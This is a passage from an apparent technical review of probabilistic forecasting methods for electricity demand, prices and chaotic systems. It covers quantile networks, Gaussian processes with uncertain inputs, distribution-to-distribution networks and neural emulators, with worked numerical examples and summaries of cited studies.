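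Unlike the Irish and French experiments, this one changes the point forecast according to the predicted uncertainty of its input. However, the predicted error depends on the time of day and on temperature changes, so the gain may instead come from identifying hours when a different demand model would be better even with perfect weather forecasts. Choosing a model using the same time and temperature information, without predicting the error, would separate the two effects.

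### The cost of more sources and models

Each extra weather source needs a daily supply of forecasts and an archive for training, which becomes outdated as the forecasts change. De Vilmarest and colleagues fitted their fixed weights to 2021–22 only, because earlier weather forecasts no longer represented the current ones. Equal weights need no fitting and provided most of the gain.

Further sources would bring less than the first three. With *M* sources, the squared error of the equal-weight average is

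*C* + (*V* − *C*)/*M*

where *V* is the sources' average squared error and *C* is the average product of two sources' errors. The 2024 figures imply that a fourth source of similar quality, with errors as closely related to the others, would lower RMSE from 957 to about 948 MW. Even an unlimited number of such sources would only lower it to about 921 MW, because the remaining error is common to all of them. It includes weather that every source gets wrong and the demand model's own mistakes.

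The Irish method needs only one weather forecast but more models. It uses four networks for each of the 24 hours, or 96 in all, and Fay and Ringwood tried sizes from one to seven nodes in each of two layers. Searching all 49 combinations separately for every network would take 4,704 training runs before setting any weights. Accuracy got markedly worse when they cut the training record to three years or less. Li's first method takes less computation, since it needs only one temperature forecast and changes only the data used to choose the model. But it requires several years of archived forecasts, which Fay and Ringwood did not have.

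## Neural networks and Gaussian processes that produce or accept distributions

In most of the experiments so far, the distributions came from weather ensembles or past forecast errors, and the downstream models took single numbers as inputs, either quantiles or one scenario at a time. A neural network can instead produce the distribution of an input, and some machine learning models can take a whole distribution as an input and average over it in one step. Researchers who produce distributions rarely test a downstream forecast, so the evidence about point forecasts comes from a model that accepts distributions.

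### Networks that output quantiles

A neural network that makes point forecasts usually has one output and learns by minimising squared error. To forecast quantiles, the modeller gives it one output for each probability level and minimises the average pinball loss over all levels and past cases.

QR minimises the same loss but fits a straight line for each quantile level. A network can fit curves and use many inputs at once, which could matter for the point forecast. For example, a network given the spread of a weather ensemble could learn to widen its quantiles on uncertain days, whereas the German QR quantiles could not widen in this way.

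Tian, Charantonis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Regression, Variational Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models for Uncertainty Quantification*, used a quantile network to estimate surface wind speeds weeks ahead. Its input is the large-scale pressure pattern, which is easier to forecast than local wind. They took an existing network and changed its last layer from one output per location to ten, one for each quantile level from 5% to 95% in steps of 10%. After training it on past weather, they ran it on every member of an ECMWF ensemble and pooled the results, so 50 members would give 500 wind speeds for each location.

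The pool covers both uncertainty about the pressure pattern and the range of local winds that can occur under the same pattern. The Swedish power scenarios were too narrow because they lacked an equivalent of this local variation. Pooling ten quantiles still loses a little spread, because no value represents the outermost 5% on either side. For a normal distribution, the variance of the ten quantiles is 12% below the true variance. A downstream model that averaged over them would therefore under-correct for curvature by about 12%.

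### An invertible network that spreads out a point forecast

*Quantifying and Interpreting Uncertainty in Time Series Forecasting* (Phipps, 2024) describes a method that, like HS and QR, starts from a point forecast made by any model. The method uses a *conditional invertible neural network*, which learns during training to convert past values of the variable into numbers that follow a normal distribution. The network is invertible because every output corresponds to exactly one input, so it can also run backwards. It is conditional because the conversion can depend on other information, such as the time of day.

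To make a distribution, the forecaster converts the point forecast to the normal scale, adds random deviations there, and runs the network backwards to convert each result into the original units. A fixed formula can stand in for the network to show the effect. For a wind farm with a capacity of 100 MW, let the conversion be

*z* = ln(*x* / (100 − *x*))

and let the deviations be 0.5 in either direction:

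| Point forecast | *z* | *z* with deviations | Converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 0 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 37.8 and 62.2 MW |
| 90 MW | 2.2 | 1.7 and 2.7 | 84.5 and 93.7 MW |

The same deviations give a range of 24 MW at half capacity and 9 MW near full capacity. The range is also lopsided near the limit, and it always stays between 0 and 100 MW. With historical simulation, the forecaster has to cut off impossible values afterwards.

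Phipps found that the method outperformed benchmark probabilistic forecasts on common error measures. A further step automatically tunes the distribution for a chosen measure without retraining the point forecasting model. These results concern only the quality of the distribution.

In a downstream model, the new quantiles would still be functions of the point forecast and the conditions. Because these functions are curved, they could help a linear price model the same way the ReLU control did.

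### Networks and simpler methods on German prices

Lebedev, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models*, compared 15 ways of forecasting the distribution of German day-ahead prices, using December 2023 to November 2024 as the test year. Their basic network has two layers of 1,024 units and outputs a mean and a variance for each hour of the next day. They also averaged ten such networks, and tried *dropout*, which combines 30 runs of a single network with random parts switched off in each run.

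The statistical alternative is a linear regression fitted with LASSO, much like the large price model in the German experiment. Lebedev and colleagues fitted it to four lengths of past data and averaged the four point forecasts. To get a distribution, they used either CP or *quantile regression averaging*, which is QR with the four point forecasts as inputs.

| Method | MAE | CRPS | Outcomes inside the 90% interval |
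|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast with HS | 24.88 | 9.63 | 90.4% |
| Network | 17.21 | 6.39 | 81.5% |
| Network with CP | 17.21 | 6.33 | 87.9% |
| Ten networks | 16.58 | 6.09 | 85.8% |
| Network with dropout | 16.12 | 5.90 | 87.4% |
| LASSO with quantile regression averaging | 12.67 | 4.67 | 88.6% |
| LASSO with CP | 12.67 | 4.67 | 91.4% |

The MAE and CRPS are in EUR/MWh, and the CRPS again omits the factor of 2. The comparison with HS is unfair because Lebedev and colleagues applied HS only to a naive forecast that repeats the price of the previous day or week. They also fitted a normal distribution to the past errors instead of using the errors themselves.

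The CRPS is between 37% and 39% of the MAE in every row, so nearly all the differences in CRPS reflect the accuracy of the point forecast, and the method used to build a distribution around it hardly matters. An exception, not shown in the table, is an "evidential" network, designed to estimate its own uncertainty in a single run. It had the lowest MAE of all the networks, 15.94, but its 90% intervals contained only 13% of the outcomes, and its CRPS was 7.51. Replacing its intervals with CP intervals lowered the CRPS to 5.91.

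The linear model's lead doesn't prove that networks are worse at this task. Lebedev and colleagues suggest that a difference in training may have contributed. They refitted the regressions for every forecast, while the networks learned from a fixed period that ended in November 2022, a year before the test began. That period included the peak of the energy crisis but none of the calmer market that followed.

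They give no running times and write only that the linear models need considerably less computing power. The design of the experiment gives some idea of the difference. The search for good network settings took 200 trials of three training runs each, or 600 runs for each type of network. The linear model needs 96 LASSO regressions, one for each combination of hour and length of past data, and these take little enough computing to repeat every day.

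Lebedev and colleagues also used the price intervals to trade with a simulated battery. The battery buys in the hour with the lowest forecast price and sells in the hour with the highest, and the ends of the intervals set the price limits for its bids. With 98% intervals, the CP version of the linear model earned 22,108 euros over the year and the quantile regression version earned 10,298 euros, although their CRPS values were almost identical. With 70% intervals, the quantile regression version earned 28,476 euros and the CP version 26,388 euros. The CRPS is therefore a poor guide to which distribution suits a particular use. This test measures how useful a distribution is for trading decisions, and the distribution is not fed into another forecasting model.

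*Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (August 2026) is a much larger comparison of the simpler methods. It applies HS, CP, QR and GARCH, a method in which the error variance depends on recent errors, to three classical forecasting models, using 14,407 monthly series from a forecasting competition. Averaged over forecast horizons, all the variants improved on the models' default distributions, and they generally needed little extra computation.

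In 11 of 12 comparisons, errors on the data used to fit the model (training errors) gave better distributions than errors on new data. Using training errors also avoids recreating past forecasts, which can take a lot of computing. They probably work well here because the classical models have few parameters and the series are short. A large model fits its own training data too closely. In an ordinary regression with 205 coefficients and 728 days, for example, the variance of the training errors would be about 28% below the true error variance. A neural network or a large price model would therefore still need errors on new data.

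### Averaging a Gaussian process over an uncertain input

A *Gaussian process* (GP) is a regression method that bases its prediction on how close the new input is to past inputs. For a single input *x*, the prediction is

*f*(*x*) = Σ β_j × exp(−(*x* − *x*_j)² / (2*w*²))

Here *x*_j are the past inputs, and the weights β_j come from the past outcomes. The exponential term, called the *squared-exponential kernel*, equals 1 when the new input matches a past one and falls towards zero as the two move apart, at a rate set by the length *w*.

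If the input is uncertain and has a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *s*², the correct point forecast under squared error is the average of *f* over that distribution. Many models can only approximate this average by running many scenarios, but a GP has an exact formula for it.

The kernel has the shape of a normal density centred on *x*_j with variance *w*², multiplied by *w*√(2π). Averaging it over the input therefore means integrating the product of two normal densities, one centred on *x*_j and the other on *m*. That integral is the density, at zero, of the difference between two independent normal variables. The difference has mean *m* − *x*_j and variance *w*² + *s*², so the integral is

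exp(−(*m* − *x*_j)² / (2(*w*² + *s*²))) / √(2π(*w*² + *s*²))

Multiplying by *w*√(2π) gives the average of the kernel:

*w* / √(*w*² + *s*²) × exp(−(*m* − *x*_j)² / (2(*w*² + *s*²)))

The averaged prediction is the sum of these terms with the same weights β_j. Input uncertainty makes each bump lower and wider. When *s* is zero, the formula returns the plug-in forecast.

Suppose the GP predicts how far the electricity price lies above its average and was trained on a single day, when the residual load was 60 GW and the price was 40 EUR/MWh above average. With *w* = 3 GW and noise-free data, the weight is 40.

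| Uncertainty of the load forecast (*s*) | Prediction at 60 GW | Prediction at 66 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 GW (plug-in) | 40.0 | 5.4 |
| 1 GW | 37.9 | 6.3 |
| 4 GW | 24.0 | 11.7 |

The averaged prediction is lower at 60 GW, where the fitted curve bends downwards, and higher at 66 GW, where it bends upwards. The second-order approximation from the first section works well for an uncertainty of 1 GW, giving 37.8 at the peak. For 4 GW it gives 4.4 instead of 24, because the curve changes shape within the range of likely inputs.

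The example also shows that the prediction of a GP of this kind returns to the average price as the input becomes more uncertain or moves further from the data. A real supply curve keeps rising at high loads, so the prediction at 66 GW is poor whether or not the model averages over the input. More data would fix this within the range of past loads but not beyond it.

Input uncertainty also adds to the variance of the forecast. The total is the average of the GP's own variance over the possible inputs, plus the variance of its predictions across those inputs. Suppose the GP's prior standard deviation for the price is 40 EUR/MWh. At exactly 60 GW its own variance is zero, because the training data include a noise-free price for that load, so a plug-in forecast would treat the price as certain. With an input uncertainty of 4 GW, the GP's own variance averages 850 and its predictions have a variance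 of 174. The total is 1,024, or a standard deviation of 32 EUR/MWh.

### Forecasts a hundred steps ahead

Girard, Rasmussen and colleagues derived these formulas for any number of inputs in *Gaussian Process Priors With Uncertain Inputs*. They wanted to forecast a series many steps ahead with a model that predicts only one step, which requires using the model's own forecasts as inputs. After the first step, the newest input is uncertain, and the uncertainty accumulates. The plug-in method passes on only the point forecasts, while Girard and colleagues pass on the means, the variances and the covariances between successive steps.

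Their main test uses the Mackey–Glass equation, a standard source of chaotic data, in which small differences grow quickly. They trained the model on 100 points and used the latest 16 values as inputs, so from step 17 onwards all the inputs were forecasts. The table gives the errors of forecasts 100 steps ahead over 500 test points, for a series rescaled to a variance of 1.

| Method | MAE | Mean squared error | RMSE |
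|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 0.541 | 0.461 | 0.679 |
| Exact average | 0.457 | 0.340 | 0.583 |
| Random samples | 0.489 | 0.377 | 0.614 |

At each step, the approximate method uses the GP's prediction at the mean of the inputs as its mean. Its point forecasts are therefore plug-in forecasts, and only its variances account for input uncertainty. Comparing it with the exact method directly tests the effect of averaging over the input distribution. Exact averaging lowered RMSE by 14% and MAE by 15%.

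Averaging can help a lot here because a chaotic forecast eventually gets the timing of the ups and downs wrong. A plug-in forecast still swings by the full amount, while averaging reduces the swings as uncertainty grows. If the plug-in forecast had lost all connection with the outcome, its mean squared error would be about 2, compared with 1 for always forecasting the average.

The random samples gave a larger error than the exact formula. They should have approximated the true average more closely, because the formula treats the distribution as normal again after every step. If Girard and colleagues used 50 samples, as in their plots, sampling noise would add roughly 0.02 to the mean squared error when the forecast variance is 1, which would explain only about half of the difference. Some of the formula's advantage may therefore be specific to this series and a small training set.

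A second test compared forecasts ten steps ahead for a simulated chemical process that controls acidity. Girard and colleagues used the approximate method, so passing on the input uncertainty did not change the point forecasts. They scored the distributions by the negative logarithm of the probability density at the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.62 with input uncertainty and 1,980 without it. The latter means that outcomes typically lay about 60 of the forecast's standard deviations from the point forecast.

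The experiment omits an obvious comparison with a separate model trained to forecast 100 steps ahead from known values. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) explains that such direct models avoid uncertain inputs but require more data and a separate model for each horizon. Like a demand model trained on weather forecasts, a direct model needs no correction afterwards.

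The same review separates methods that allow for input uncertainty only when predicting from those that also do so in training. Girard and colleagues' method allows for it only when predicting. Their formula assumes that *f* describes the response to the true input, so applying it to a GP fitted to past load forecasts would count some of the uncertainty twice. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty on the Inputs of Gaussian Process Models* (2014) builds on their work with a method that can also treat the training inputs as uncertain.

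GPs need a lot of computation for long records. Finding the weights requires solving a system of equations, one for each past case, and the work grows with the cube of the number of cases. A model for a single hour of the day with 728 past days is easy to fit, but eight years of hourly data would take roughly 900,000 times as much work unless the modeller used an approximation.

### A network that takes a distribution and returns one

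*A Distribution-to-Distribution Neural Framework for Probabilistic Forecasting of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Yang, Du and Aslett, 2026) solves the same multi-step problem with a neural network. The network accepts a distribution and outputs another, which becomes its next input.

A network needs a fixed list of numbers as its input, so Yang and colleagues describe each distribution by its closeness to a set of reference values. For every reference value *c*, they calculate the average of exp(−(*X* − *c*)² / (2ℓ²)) over the distribution of *X*, where the length ℓ is one of the quantities the network learns. This is the same average as in the GP formula, so it needs no sampling when the distribution is normal. With ℓ = 3 GW and three reference values, three load forecasts that all have a mean of 60 GW look like this:

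| Load forecast | Near 54 GW | Near 60 GW | Near 66 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60 GW | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Normal, standard deviation 4 GW | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Either 54 or 66 GW, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

A plug-in model would treat all three forecasts alike. Yang and colleagues' actual network uses 50 reference values for each variable and outputs a weighted mixture of five normal distributions, which can have several peaks. The description of a mixture is the weighted average of the descriptions of its parts, so they can feed the output directly back into the network.

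Training maximises the logarithm of the density that the network gives to the actual outcome. It starts with forecasts one step ahead and gradually extends to as many as 128 steps, using the network's own output distributions as inputs.

Yang and colleagues tested the network only on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations, with random noise added to the observations. They compared it with a 128-member ensemble that uses the true equations. The ensemble was a strong competitor when there was little noise, but as the noise increased, networks trained on 64 or 128 steps matched or beat it at almost every lead time. The network received five successive time steps, while the ensemble started from a simple distribution around one noisy observation. Yang and colleagues attribute the result partly to the network estimating the starting state better.

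The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of accepting distributions, because it doesn't include the same network with single numbers as inputs. Yang and colleagues also score only the distributions and report no RMSE or MAE.

Their results show that the network depends heavily on the kinds of distribution in its training data. They also trained separate networks for fixed lead times of 1, 2, 4 and up to 128 steps, always starting from a normal distribution. Chaining these networks, for example 4 + 2 + 1 to reach seven steps, gave erratic and poor forecasts because the later networks received distributions unlike any in their training data. A network trained on only 32 steps did better at long lead times when the observations were noisier, probably because noisy data exposed it to wider and less regular distributions.

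The current version describes each variable separately, so it has the same limitation as separate quantiles for load and renewables. Describing the variables jointly is possible but takes many more numbers. Load, wind and solar for 24 hours make 72 variables, and a joint normal distribution over them has 2,628 variances and covariances.

### Replacing thousands of simulations with one network

A model that accepts a distribution can also save computing time. Taylor and Buizza ran their demand network once for each of 51 weather scenarios, which takes little computation, but a slow simulation may need thousands of runs for every new input distribution. An *emulator* is a fast model that learns to reproduce the results of a slower one.

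Haario, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCMC Informed Neural Emulators for Uncertainty Quantification in Dynamical Systems*, built a neural emulator of FaIR, a simple climate model that converts greenhouse gas emissions into temperatures. Both the current level of emissions and the model's 20 parameters are uncertain. The emulator takes as inputs the shape (normal or skewed), location and width of the distribution of current emissions, along with the scenario for future emissions. It outputs the 5% and 95% quantiles of the future temperature.

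Haario and colleagues train on simulated temperatures, not quantiles. For each case, they choose an input distribution, draw one emissions value from it, draw one set of parameters that fits past climate records, and run FaIR once. Over many cases with similar input distributions, the output that minimises the pinball loss at 95% is the value that 95% of the simulated temperatures stay below.

The emulator takes 0.0006 seconds for each new input distribution, while 5,000 runs of FaIR take about 20 seconds. On average, its 90% intervals contained 90.04% of the simulated temperatures and were about 1% wider than the intervals from direct simulation.

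Haario and colleagues' network has only two layers of 20 units, and they trained it in seconds on an ordinary computer. Producing the data takes most of the time. They used 350,000 cases for training and 75,000 for validation, which take about 28 minutes to simulate at 5,000 runs per 20 seconds. Directly simulating 85 input distributions would take as long, so the emulator saves time only if the forecaster needs more than 85. Test data take longer to produce, because checking a quantile requires many runs with the same input distribution. Sampling the plausible parameter values beforehand also takes time.

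For a point forecast, a modeller could train the same kind of network on the same data with squared error instead of pinball loss. The network would then learn the mean of the simulated outcomes for each input distribution, which a plug-in forecast misses. Haario and colleagues describe this approach for a small chemical model. It could also work for the German supply-curve model that Ghelasi and colleagues run on many random combinations of inputs. However, an emulator reproduces any faults in the simulation and is reliable only for input distributions like those in its training data. Haario and colleagues prove a bound on the extra error, which grows with the distance between the training distribution and the one the emulator is used on.

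### When the inputs become less reliable

Al-Shareeda, Ozdemir and Jeon (2027), in *Learning-based probabilistic load forecasting with post-hoc and in-model uncertainty*, tested whether a network that outputs quantiles spreads them further apart when its inputs get worse. They forecast the electricity demand of a smart building. Engineers often train such models on detailed measurements, but the building may later supply only hourly data with some variables missing. Another procedure must then reconstruct the missing inputs, and its errors carry over into the forecast.

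Reconstructed inputs raised the quantile score, an error measure based on pinball loss, by 106%. The width of the intervals hardly changed.

This is expected, because a quantile network learns in training how far demand deviates from its forecasts when the inputs are as accurate as the training data. Less reliable inputs should not change the widths of its intervals unless something in those inputs indicates that they are less reliable.

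As a rough calculation, suppose that the forecast errors are normal and the intervals were correct for the original inputs. If the spread of the forecast stays the same, a 106% increase in the CRPS implies that a typical error has become 1.92 times as large. A 90% interval would then contain only about 61% of outcomes. Widening the intervals to the right size would reduce the increase only from 106% to 92%. Most of the increase would come from a less accurate centre, so correcting the intervals alone would do little for the point forecast.

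Training the network on inputs reconstructed in the same way should help with both problems. Minimising the pinball loss would then produce wider quantiles and a weaker response to unreliable inputs, just as refitting a demand model on weather forecasts shrinks its response to temperature. If the quality of the reconstruction varies from day to day, the network also needs a measure of that quality as an input, such as the number of missing values.

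Al-Shareeda and colleagues also compared networks that learn quantiles directly with networks that make a point forecast and add quantiles of past errors, much as HS does. Which method worked better depended on the type of network. For the most accurate type, a transformer designed for time series, learning the quantiles directly gave intervals about a fifth as wide as those from adding past errors, at the coverage closest to the target.

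### The comparison these studies leave out

None of these studies feeds quantiles from HS, QR and a neural network into the same downstream point forecast. Uniejewski and Ziel's German price experiment comes closest, but it includes no quantiles from a network, and both of its price models are linear.

A fuller test would use two sets of quantiles from a neural network, one made from the point forecast alone and one that also uses the spread of a weather ensemble. It would run a linear and a non-linear price model with each set and without quantiles. If the quantiles made from the point forecast alone improved only the linear model, they would mainly be supplying curves that a non-linear model can fit itself. If the quantiles that use the ensemble spread also improved the non-linear model, the likely reason would be that they carry information about the day's uncertainty. A control should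 give the price model the ensemble spread directly, because a flexible model might then not need quantiles.
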